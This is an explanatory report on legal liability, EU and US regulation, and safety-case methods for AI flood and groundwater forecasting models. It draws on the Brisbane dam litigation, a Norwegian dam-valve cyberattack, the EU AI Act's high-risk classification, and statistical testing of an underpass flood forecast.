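In January 2011, engineers released a large volume of water from Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Queensland. The release and heavy rain in the catchment together flooded homes and businesses. The owner of a sports shop sued on behalf of nearly 7,000 people and organisations, according to Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence*. The defendants were Seqwater, which owned the dam; SunWater, which managed its flood operations; and the State of Queensland.

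In November 2019 the trial court found that the engineers' manual required them to use rain forecasts to choose a strategy and guide releases, and to put dam safety and the prevention of urban flooding ahead of keeping rural bridges open. The court held that the engineers had failed to follow the manual in these and other respects, and that the defendants were liable for losses caused by the engineers' negligence, according to a summary of the judgment published by the law firm Maurice Blackburn (2019).

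In *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Auth* (2019), the parties disagreed about whether the manual meant the reservoir's actual level or the level predicted from forecast rain. An engineer who waits for the actual level to rise acts later than one who relies on the prediction. According to the judgment, the manual did not have the force of law, but it determined what the duty of care required, and a dam owner who complied with it was exempt from liability.

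SunWater and Queensland settled for A$440 million, according to Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal*, and a judge approved the agreement in May 2021. Seqwater continued alone, and in September 2021 three appeal judges set aside the decision against it, according to *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021). One issue in the appeal was a Queensland law that sets a lower standard of care for public authorities, as Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* explains.

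Dam operators may still owe a duty of care to people downstream despite the reversal. Seqwater at first disputed that it had this duty but dropped the argument shortly before the hearing, according to Maurice Blackburn. Operators elsewhere can't safely infer from the two rulings that they may ignore forecasts or that ignoring one is automatically negligent. The case concerned people reading rain forecasts under Queensland law, and courts in other countries may take a different view. Any statutory duties for AI in infrastructure would apply separately.

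The operating manual needs to be written with great care. If it requires staff to use a model's forecast, a dispatcher who ignores the forecast will have to explain why. If it has no rule on forecasts, a dispatcher who follows a bad recommendation may have trouble showing that relying on it was reasonable. A good manual would name the model, the storms it has been tested on, the gauges staff must check first, and an engineer with the authority to overrule the model. It should also state whether trigger levels are measured or predicted.

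The operator should store each recommendation with its input data and model version, along with the dispatcher's decision and reason. A court might later need to know which recommendation was on the screen when a dispatcher opened a gate. Software like Ningbo's would issue more than 1,100 recommendations in a four-day flood, and the Brisbane trial, which took 130 days, ended more than eight years after the flood.

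### A valve opened from outside

A water authority can lose control of its equipment without using any AI. On 7 April 2025, hackers broke into the remote control system for a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and opened the valve. About 500 litres a second flowed out for four hours before anyone detected and stopped the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). That is roughly 7,200 cubic metres. No one was injured, and SecurityWeek reports that the water posed no danger to the surrounding area. In August 2025 the head of Norway's domestic security service blamed Russian hackers.

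The four-hour delay is the most worrying detail because the same delay at a larger gate above a town could be disastrous. An alarm that compares the valve's position with a log of approved commands could reveal such an intrusion within minutes. It should run on separate equipment, so that someone who takes over the control system can't also switch off the alarm. Operators can also fit a mechanical stop that limits how far a remote command can open a valve, and require someone on site to open it further.

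A learned controller needs these protections too, and it gives attackers another way to tamper with the valve. An attacker who can falsify a water level or a rain forecast may get the controller to open the valve without breaking into the valve's own controls. The command would look legitimate in the log. The mechanical stop would still limit the flow, and an independent gauge downstream could still raise the alarm.

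## When the law treats a flood or groundwater model as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on some AI systems that protect roads and water supplies. Whether these duties cover a flood or groundwater model depends on its purpose and who operates it, not on its accuracy. A forecast that triggers road closures can be covered, but a public flood map or a groundwater forecast for routine pumping usually isn't. It is unclear whether a storm drain controller is covered. The duties apply from 2 December 2027. The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI in infrastructure, and its binding water laws don't require forecasts to be accurate.

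### What the Act says

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers (developers) and deployers (operators) must meet extra requirements. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation" of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

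The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), a regulation that amends the Act, clarified the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety of ...", or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety or property.

The Omnibus also excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That condition does not mention property, so software that only schedules pumps to save electricity might escape the rules if its failure could flood an empty basement but hurt nobody.

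The provider decides the intended purpose, but its sales materials count as evidence of it. A company that advertises its forecast as a way to keep drivers out of deep water can't easily argue that the forecast has no safety purpose.

The model must also be an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. A random forest trained on flood reports fits this definition. It is less clear whether surrogate models do, because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude physics simulations that use machine learning to run faster. The supplier of a surrogate trained on TUFLOW could cite that passage, but the argument may not succeed because a surrogate replaces the simulation when it makes a forecast.

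### How the Commission reads the text

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the infrastructure entry as covering a safety component only if its operator is a "critical entity", an organisation that an EU country has identified as essential under a 2022 directive on resilience. The same forecast could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another.

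An operator does not have to tell its suppliers that it is a critical entity. The European Commission expects some suppliers to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and notes that operators can require this by contract without revealing their status.

Many cities may fall outside the rules for road traffic, which exclude public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity. It is clearly essential to the work of a national road agency, but may not be for a council that also runs schools and parks.

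The draft guidelines also require a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's introductory text, covers systems that directly protect either the infrastructure or people and property. The difference matters for floods because a barrier across a flooded underpass protects drivers but does little for the road.

The Commission doesn't apply the narrow test consistently in its examples. They include software that adjusts traffic lights and a translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers, but neither does much to protect the road surface.

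The examples also conflict on systems that only give advice. On its help page *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission treats software that warns a grid control centre of a coming power cut as outside the rules, partly because it does not act by itself. The same page applies the rules to software that detects unusual grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, although a person makes the decision in both cases. The draft guidelines state elsewhere that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by adding an approval button.

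These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. They also predate the amended definition. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). It may have to give more weight to the consequences of a system's failure, because under the amended Act these alone can be enough to meet the definition.

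### Four uses, four answers

The classifications below are inferences from the amended Act and the draft guidelines.

| Use | Covered? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater forecast that guides pumping for supply | Usually not | Routine planning is not a safety function |
| Street forecast that closes roads | Yes, if the road authority is a critical entity | It exists to prevent harm to drivers |
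| Public flood map | No | It informs people but does not operate infrastructure |
| Storm drain controller | Uncertain | The Act does not name drainage or flood defence |

A water company that uses a groundwater forecast to decide which wells to pump next month is planning its supply. The closest official example is software that forecasts electricity demand, which the European Commission places outside the rules because other systems handle safety. A bad groundwater forecast could still leave a town short of water. The draft guidelines distinguish an effect on a service's availability from direct physical harm, although Recital 55 also mentions serious disruption to social and economic life.

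The answer changes if the forecast protects the water itself. Heavy pumping near a coast can draw seawater into a well. If a critical supplier uses a model's forecasts to decide when to stop the pumps, before salt makes the water unsafe to drink, the model has a safety function and is probably covered.

A street flood forecast that lowers a barrier or changes a traffic signal is meant to keep people out of dangerous water. The draft guidelines include a close parallel: software that links live water levels to the management of locks for road traffic when there is a risk of flooding. On the most natural reading, this use is therefore covered if the operator is a critical entity.

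Whether the model is high-risk is less certain when a supervisor sees the forecast on a screen and closes the road. The draft guidelines exclude traffic analysis that offers insights without directly triggering changes. But if staff nearly always close the roads that the forecast flags, it has much the same effect as an automatic barrier. The provider could also try to claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task. It would have to document its reasons and register the system.

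Public flood maps such as Google's Flood Hub come close to the definition of a safety component because they are meant to reduce danger to people, but they do not manage a road or a water supply.

A public flood map can become high-risk if a city connects it to its equipment. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A critical road authority that used a public map to operate its barriers could become responsible for testing and documenting a model it did not build. The original developer must normally help, unless it has clearly ruled out conversion to high-risk use.

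A map could also become high-risk under another entry in Annex III, which covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. A public flood map does neither, but a version that ranks neighbourhoods for rescue boats might qualify, whether or not a critical entity runs it.

Software that controls storm drains by opening valves and starting pumps can cause a flood if it fails, so it seems to meet the second part of the definition. It is harder to show that storm drainage counts as "supply of water". The draft guidelines extend that phrase to the collection and treatment of waste water. EU law defines urban waste water as household waste water, alone or mixed with industrial waste water or rain. A sewer that carries both sewage and rain fits this definition, but a drain that carries only rain does not clearly fit.

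The only official example about sewers is software that predicts overflows affecting drinking water, which the Commission includes because of the danger to that water. It is therefore unclear whether a controller for rainwater ponds, like those in the Norfolk simulations, is high-risk. A supplier could argue that it belongs to no listed category, and a regulator could reply that the drains protect a road, as in the example about locks. The same uncertainty applies to flood barriers.

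The draft guidelines also recommend considering whether another system could prevent the harm. A separate float switch that opens a valve when a pond is too full would weaken the case for calling the learned controller a safety component. This gives suppliers a useful incentive to add backups, but a controller could also fall outside the rules because of a switch that nobody has tested for years.

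A controller sold as part of a pump or gate may instead fall under EU machinery law. The European Parliament and Council moved AI in machinery to that law, which is to contain similar requirements by 2 August 2028.

### What a covered provider and operator must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the duties in full. The table lists the main ones.

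| Subject | Provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level | Follow the instructions, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and identify gaps | Ensure the same for any input data it controls |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
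| Human oversight | Enable staff to understand, overrule and safely stop the system | Assign trained staff with the authority to do so |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and declare it, with the measures used | Monitor the system in use |
| Security | Protect against tampering, including false training data and deceptive inputs | Follow the provider's security instructions |

The risk management duty requires a provider to choose its measures and thresholds before testing. It could not run a street forecast on four storms and then pick the cut-off that makes the results look best. Praharaj and colleagues appear to have chosen their cut-off for Waze reports in roughly that way. This is a weakness in a study, and a provider who did the same with a covered product would breach the duty.

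The data rules would require a provider of the Norfolk models to identify the underpasses missing from its training data, the small number of deep floods and the lack of storms like that of August 2026. The Act presumes that a system trained and tested on local data meets the requirement to reflect its geographical setting. The data may still be unrepresentative in other ways, such as in the size of the storms.

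The rule on accuracy is the weakest because the Act sets no minimum recall and does not specify which measure to report. A provider could truthfully declare an average error of 5 cm for a model that misses half of the impassable streets, so a city has to ask for the model's recall on its own roads. The instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that reduce accuracy, so they should at least warn about storms larger than those in the training data.

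Staff must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output, and the provider must help them stay aware of the tendency to accept it automatically. Staying aware would be hard when recommendations arrive every five minutes, as in Ningbo. The system must also be able to stop "in a safe state". A single stop setting may not be enough for a drain valve whose safe position changes with the tide.

An operator that suspects its system has become dangerous must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Switching off a forecast or controller during a storm can itself be dangerous, so the operator needs a fallback tested beforehand, such as the old pump rules or crews who know which roads to watch.

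Six months is too short a time to keep logs after a serious flood, because a liability case, like the one in Brisbane, can last for years. The provider must keep its technical documents for ten years, and an operator would be wise to keep the logs from major storms for at least as long.

### Where the duties are lighter

Public bodies that use high-risk AI must usually assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from this assessment. It also keeps infrastructure systems out of the EU-wide database, so each country registers its own. Secrecy can protect a pump station from attackers, but it also makes it harder for residents to find out that AI controls the pumps.

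For most uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. A provider that misjudges its flood model may therefore not learn of the mistake until an authority investigates or the model fails.

If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, a civil protection authority may start using a high-risk system before it is authorised and request authorisation during or after use. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system and discard the results. The technical requirements still apply, because the regulator can authorise the system only if it meets them.

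### When the duties begin

The duties for systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and the final amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

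A provider that has lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep supplying that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. In 2028, a city could therefore buy an older flood model that has never met the high-risk requirements. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

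The phrase "significant change" is hard to apply to flood models. Adding last winter's storms to the training data might count as routine maintenance, but replacing a random forest with an LSTM probably would not. If retraining ends the concession, a supplier has a reason not to update an outdated model. Before accepting a model under the old rules, a buyer should ask how the supplier plans to update it.

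For all four uses, including those that are not high-risk, providers and operators must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, so they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

### The United States in late 2026

No general federal law in the United States imposes duties like these on flood or groundwater models. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which recommends separate tasks for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society. An advisory board created under an executive order of President Biden helped to develop it, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees,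 including that board. The framework can still serve as a checklist.

More specific advice came in December 2025 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in the United States and abroad. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers the equipment and software that run physical systems such as pumps and gates. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it at all, test and govern it, keep people in charge, and make sure the system can fail safely. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions, which is relevant to the experimental pump system that Tian and colleagues simulated. This advice fits a drainage engineer's needs better than much of the AI Act does, but operators face no penalty for ignoring it.

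NIST, the federal standards institute, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework, which is also voluntary, helps organisations identify, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. NIST has been preparing a version for critical infrastructure.

Some older laws do bind water utilities. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and prepare an emergency plan. The assessment covers computers and other automated systems, so it should include any software that controls a utility's wells. But the law sets no accuracy standard for groundwater forecasts, and it doesn't cover storm drains. Clean Water Act permits limit the pollution that leaves a city's drains but don't address whether the drains prevent floods.

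States can add their own rules. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators to have a risk management policy if they let AI control critical infrastructure, and the policy must take account of recognised guidance such as NIST's. Elsewhere, a city can require a supplier to follow parts of the CISA or NIST guidance by writing them into the purchase contract for a flood model.

### Slower warnings or no recourse

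The main argument against strict rules is that they delay useful tools. The European Parliament and Council accept a version of this argument, since they narrowed the definition partly because the old one risked covering more systems than the danger justified. The Trump administration argues more broadly that regulation holds back American AI. Neither was writing specifically about flood warnings, but the argument applies to them. A city could flood while a small company spends a year documenting a forecast that already works better than waiting for residents to phone.

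This concern is weaker than it first appears, because the EU's rules do not cover most purely informational warnings. They mainly burden software that closes roads or controls water. However, this difference creates an incentive to sell a forecast as "information only" and leave a tired supervisor to act on it at night. That would reduce paperwork, but drivers might be less safe than with a well-tested automatic barrier.

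Supporters of binding rules argue that voluntary guidance gives people no protection they can enforce. European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, joined more than a hundred other organisations in opposing the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 because they believed it would weaken legally enforceable protections. In Norfolk, a resident whose street floods after a software error can't hold the city to the CISA principles, because they are voluntary.

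European residents would have somewhat more recourse, but it would be limited. They can complain to a regulator, which can demand the provider's documents, but the EU AI Act's right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision does not extend to critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules would probably not help a driver misled by a public flood map.

The case for binding duties is strongest where residents can't choose whether to rely on the model. People living below a retention pond have to rely on the software that opens its valve, while a driver can check a flood map against the weather forecast or the view from the window. Yet the Act is least clear about software that controls valves.

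## What a safety case for a street flood forecast would have to show

The EU AI Act sets no minimum recall for a flood forecast, so a city that wants to close roads based on one has to set its own standard and show that the model meets it. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a model that closes a single underpass, the hardest claim to support is that it rarely misses a flood. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 5% of floods, the city needs 59 separate floods without a miss, which takes almost ten years at six floods a year. The city can start using the model much sooner if a simple water gauge can also close the road and the model has no power to keep it open.

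### Six stages for one underpass

In an imagined service, a model predicts every five minutes the deepest water in a road underpass over the next 30 minutes. It uses a depth gauge in the underpass, rain and tide forecasts, and the state of the pumps. If the prediction reaches 15 cm, half the depth at which Shen and colleagues assume a road closes, barriers come down at both ends. Lowering the barriers and clearing the cars takes ten minutes. At the fastest rise FloodNet reported during Hurricane Ida, water would reach 15 cm in under two minutes, so only a forecast can give enough notice.

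*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method from the University of York for building such a safety case.

| Stage | Task | For the underpass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out how the model could contribute to harm, allowing for backups and staff | A missed flood could let a car drive into deep water |
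| 2. Requirements | Turn those dangers into measurable targets | Predict at least 95% of floods in time |
| 3. Data | Collect separate data for development, internal tests and final verification | Put each storm in only one of the three sets |
| 4. Learning | Build the model and record each choice | Record how the supplier chose the model's settings |
| 5. Verification | Have an independent team test the model on hidden data | Use storms the supplier has never seen |
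| 6. Deployment | Connect the model, test the whole system and monitor it | Run a trial, with a gauge as backup |

If the model fails verification, the supplier may have to collect more data, or the city may have to change the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. Preparing that much evidence for one underpass would be a lot of work, though a city could probably reuse much of it for the next one.

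AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, so the city still has to assess the pumps, barriers and signs, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, which the Norfolk researchers used to control pond valves.

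The data stage would be difficult because the Norfolk street models leave out underpasses. The supplier needs depth records from this underpass, in as many conditions as possible. Three levels of rain, three of tide, and pumps either working or failed make 18 combinations. The records may well contain no case of heavy rain at high tide with a failed pump. Hawkins and colleagues accept such gaps only if the developer justifies them.

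### Turning four hazards into requirements

The targets below are examples, and each city would have to choose its own.

| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flood | Predict at least 95% of floods that reach 15 cm | 59 separate floods without a miss |
| Late warning | Trigger the closure at least 10 minutes before the water reaches 15 cm | The same floods, counting a late closure as a miss |
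| Repeated false alarms | Cause no more than six unnecessary closures a year | At least a year of continuous running, including dry weather |
| Failed sensor that reads as dry | Detect the fault within 5 minutes and switch to a backup | Deliberate faults, such as a stuck or disconnected gauge |

With six floods a year, a miss rate of 5% allows about one missed flood every three years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else protects drivers and on how many false alarms the city would accept to avoid a miss. The Norfolk flood-map models differed in this trade-off between misses and false alarms.

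The false alarm rate per forecast is a poor guide to how many closures would be unnecessary. A model that runs every five minutes makes 105,120 forecasts a year. If 0.1% of them each caused a separate false closure, the barriers would come down about 105 times a year when there was no flood and six times when there was one. About 95% of closures would be unnecessary, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. For this reason, the CISA principles on AI in operational technology advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real events.

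The service could cut false alarms by waiting for two consecutive forecasts of 15 cm. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that similarly takes the majority result from several video frames. But waiting for a second forecast would delay warnings by five minutes, so some floods that the model now catches in time would count as misses.

A gauge that fails and reads zero is hard to notice because zero is the correct reading on most days. The system needs a second sensor of a different type, and staff should test both with real water. The verification team should also run the model on recorded floods with the gauge reading set to zero, because a model that relies heavily on the gauge may predict a dry road in pouring rain.

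### Why it takes 59 floods

If a model misses a share $m$ of floods, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent floods is $(1-m)^n$. For a miss rate of 5%,

$$0.95^{58}\approx0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx0.048.$$

A model that misses at least 5% of floods has less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. The test needs 93 floods if it allows one miss and 124 if it allows two. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% takes 299 floods without a miss.

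Even a good model could easily fail this test. One that misses only 1% of floods has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. The city should decide before the test begins how many floods to include and how many misses to allow. If it kept adding floods after each miss until the miss rate looked low enough, a poor model would have a better chance of passing.

Hundreds of readings from one storm do not count as hundreds of tests, because the same cause affects them all. If a blocked drain makes the forecast too low at 2:00, it will almost certainly still be too low at 2:05. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests as

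$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of readings, $k$ the number from each storm and $\rho$ the correlation between errors in the same storm. Twelve storms with 50 readings each give 600 readings. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 13 tests. Twelve floods without a miss leave room for a true miss rate of up to 22%.

By this standard, the published tests of street models are very small. Zahura and Goodall tested theirs on six events. Even if their random forest had predicted all six floods on a street, it could still miss as many as 39% of floods there. A test for the underpass also has to use the rain and tide forecasts available at the time, because some of the Norfolk groundwater networks that did well on observed weather failed badly on forecasts.

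Hawkins and colleagues say developers should never see the verification data, because developers could otherwise adjust a model to pass particular cases without fixing the general weakness. If the supplier uses a missed flood to improve the model, the city can no longer use that flood to test it. The city should archive the gauge readings and weather forecasts from every storm and withhold the records of some storms from the supplier, so that it can test later versions of the model on them.

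### A safety margin from past errors

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For the underpass, only the upper end matters. Conformal prediction calculates this limit from a model's past errors and works with any type of model. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) describes the common "split" version, in which the developer trains the model on one part of the data and measures its errors on another, the calibration set.

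Suppose the calibration set has nine floods. For each, the supplier takes the last forecast that left ten minutes to close the road and subtracts it from the greatest depth measured in the following half hour. In order, the errors are −4, −2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14 cm. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of future floods, the supplier adds to each forecast the error with rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

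where $n$ is the number of calibration floods and the brackets mean rounding up.

| Share of floods to cover | Rank | Margin | Upper bound for a forecast of 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 9 cm | 17 cm |
| 90% | 9 | 14 cm | 22 cm |
| 95% | 10 | Infinite | Infinite |

A forecast of 8 cm alone leaves the road open, but adding a margin of 9 or 14 cm raises the upper bound above 15 cm, and the barriers come down. For 95% coverage, the formula requires a tenth error, but there are only nine, so the bound is infinite. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) points out that such a bound is technically correct but of no practical use. A finite bound requires at least 19 calibration floods for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

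If the barriers come down whenever the upper bound reaches 15 cm, every flood that stays within its bound triggers a closure. A bound that covers 95% of floods therefore gives a recall of at least 95%. However, the promise of 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the city might have collected, and it has only one. From the distribution that Pasche and colleagues give, if the margin is the largest of $n$ errors, the chance that the bound covers less than 95% of future floods is

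$$0.95^n.$$

With 19 floods, that chance is 38%, and it falls below 5% only with 59 or more. Conformal prediction therefore needs as many floods as the direct test for the same confidence, but it also gives the size of the margin.

A large margin also causes more false alarms. With the 14 cm margin in the example, the road would close whenever the model predicts 1 cm of water, which would happen on nearly every wet day. Only a more accurate model can reduce both misses and false alarms.

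### When past errors stop being a guide

The method assumes that the past floods and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A changed drain, a relocated gauge or a wetter climate breaks this assumption. Suppose a pump wears out and every flood becomes 6 cm deeper, while the forecasts stay the same. The 14 cm margin now covers only floods whose error would have been 8 cm or less before the pump wore out. In the example, that is seven of the nine floods, or 78%, although the stated coverage is still 90%.

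*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that mild dependence between successive observations reduces coverage only slightly, and that distribution shift is the real problem. Adaptive conformal inference tries to correct for shift by changing the target after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-Z_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used for flood $t$, $\gamma$ the speed of adjustment, and $Z_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the rate and widens the next interval.

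This works poorly when floods are rare. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both 0.05, the first miss lowers the rate from 0.05 to 0.0025. A finite bound at that rate needs 399 calibration floods. With only 59, the bound would be infinite and the barriers would stay down until six more floods passed, about a year later. A smaller $\gamma$ of 0.005 avoids this but adjusts very slowly. By the formula Fang gives, the share of missed floods could still be as high as 23% after 60 floods.

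Adaptive methods suit forecasts that people can check every day. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies one to AI weather forecasts, and a city could apply a similar method to the rain forecast that feeds its flood model.

Fang also proves that if conditions can change without warning or limit, no method with bounded intervals can control each forecast's chance of a miss. The method has to set each interval before the outcome is known, so a sudden change can always push the outcome outside it. Fang's method controls the average miss rate over time, which doesn't guarantee a driver a reliable forecast on the day a drain collapses.

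Pasche and colleagues address the shortage of large floods. They fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest calibration errors and extend it beyond the data. If a share $p$ of errors exceeds a threshold $u$, the margin for a miss rate $\alpha$ is

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the curve and $\xi$ how slowly its tail shrinks. In an invented case with 100 floods, 20 errors exceed 6 cm and $\sigma$ is 3 cm. For a miss rate of 0.5%, the ordinary method gives an infinite margin. The curve gives 22 cm if $\xi$ is 0.2 but 31 cm if it is 0.4, and 20 large errors are too few to tell these values apart reliably. Pasche and colleagues therefore recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval for the margin.

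### Flood models that forecast a range

Some recent flood models produce probabilities themselves. Tkacik (2026), in *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods*, describes a river model from a team led by Penn State that uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to river records and the network learns to remove it. Such a network can produce many plausible flows for the coming hours by starting from different noise each time, and the share of flows above a danger level serves as the probability of exceeding that level.

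The researchers trained the model on hourly data from 516 US river basins for 1990 to 2003 and tested it on 2009 to 2014. It generally did better than the best existing hourly deep learning models, including at high flows. It can also take in new gauge readings without retraining, so the model that passed the tests stays the same, which would be convenient for a safety case. But Tkacik doesn't report how often the measured flow fell within the predicted range. River basins also respond to rain much more slowly than underpasses do.

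*Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) adds conformal prediction to a map of places prone to flash floods in Himachal Pradesh, India, with a target of 90% coverage. The method gives each place a set of possible labels rather than a depth. If the set contains both "flood" and "no flood", the prediction is inconclusive, and a live service could respond with a camera check.

Any such range still needs testing on local floods. The ranges that Goldenberg and colleagues added to the Norfolk LSTM became unreliable on unfamiliar streets.

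### Protection once the barriers are live

The simplest protection is a float switch that lowers the barriers when the water reaches 5 cm, whatever the model predicts. It needs its own power supply and its own connection to the barriers. In a flood that rises 1 cm a minute, the switch lowers the barriers 25 minutes before the water reaches 30 cm. At the rate measured during Ida, it leaves less than three minutes. That is enough time to stop more cars from entering, but perhaps not enough for those already inside to leave. The model therefore has to predict such fast floods early enough to give those cars the extra time they need.

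The model should be able to close the road by itself only under conditions that the verification covered:

- Both depth gauges are reporting and roughly agree.
- The forecast rain and tide are no more extreme than in the test storms, alone or in combination.
- The drains, pumps and gauges are the same as during the tests.
- The software is the approved version.

Outside these limits, the float switch stays active and the duty officer decides whether to close the underpass early. If the forecast rain is heavier than in any test storm, the officer should close the underpass early even if the model predicts a dry road.

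Software can check most of these conditions automatically. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for cars, in which a simple, verifiable monitor checks a complex model that engineers can't verify, and moves the car to a safe state when the model fails. For the underpass, the safe state depends on the weather. If a gauge fails on a dry day, it would be better to send a technician and close the road only if rain is due before the repair. Closing the road for a week while the city waits for a spare part would put staff under pressure to bypass the monitor.

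The city should log every miss, late closure and false alarm. If the float switch closes the road before the model does, the model was late or missed the flood, so the city learns of most failures without anyone driving into the water. Hawkins and colleagues also require developers to predict likely errors and plan a response to each.

The CISA principles also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. One possible threshold is two missed floods in a year. If the true miss rate were 5%, two or more misses in six floods would happen only about 3% of the time, so reaching the threshold would mean that something has probably changed. The city should then take away the model's control of the barriers until someone finds the cause.

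Each retraining produces a new model, which may fail in storms that the old one handled. The city should test the new model on the secret storms and repeat the sensor fault tests before connecting it to the barriers, even if the update is small, such as adding last winter's data. Hawkins and colleagues apply their deployment stage to updates as well as to the first installation.

The safety case should name the duty officer for every shift. The officer must be able to overrule the model, but the barriers should come down automatically because the water rises too quickly to wait for approval. The officer should reopen the road only after looking at a camera or hearing from a crew. Staff also need regular practice in closing the underpass by hand, because people who rely on automation lose that skill.

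### The objection that floods are too rare

No supplier can meet this standard for a single underpass without other evidence. In the ten years it takes to collect 59 floods, the city will replace drains, the supplier will retrain the model and the climate will change, so many of the early floods would be poor evidence about the current system.

Pooling floods from many sites shortens the time needed to test a forecast. Ten underpasses that each flood six times a year provide 60 floods a year, but far fewer independent tests if the same storms flood them all, so sites in distant cities are more useful. A good overall record can also hide a bad site. If one underpass contributed only three of the 59 floods, its own miss rate could still be as high as 63%.

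Simulation can provide thousands of storms, including some larger than any on record. But if the simulation assumes a working pump and the real one is half clogged, 59 simulated floods will all contain the same error. Simulated storms are therefore better for finding failures than for proving a low miss rate. The city can also flood a closed road with water from a hydrant. About 30 cubic metres would cover 200 square metres to a depth of 15 cm, enough to check the gauges, float switch and barriers, but not the rain forecast.

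A more modest test is whether the model does better than current practice. In a shadow deployment, the model runs on live data but does not control the barriers. Suppose the police currently close the underpass when someone phones, and that over 12 floods, both the model and the police are in time in three, only the model in eight, and only the police in one. If neither were better, there would be only about a 2% chance that the model alone would be in time in at least eight of the nine floods where the results differ. This is good evidence that the model is better than waiting for a phone call, though its miss rate could still be as high as 34%. Hawkins and colleagues accept comparison with an existing system as one basis for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

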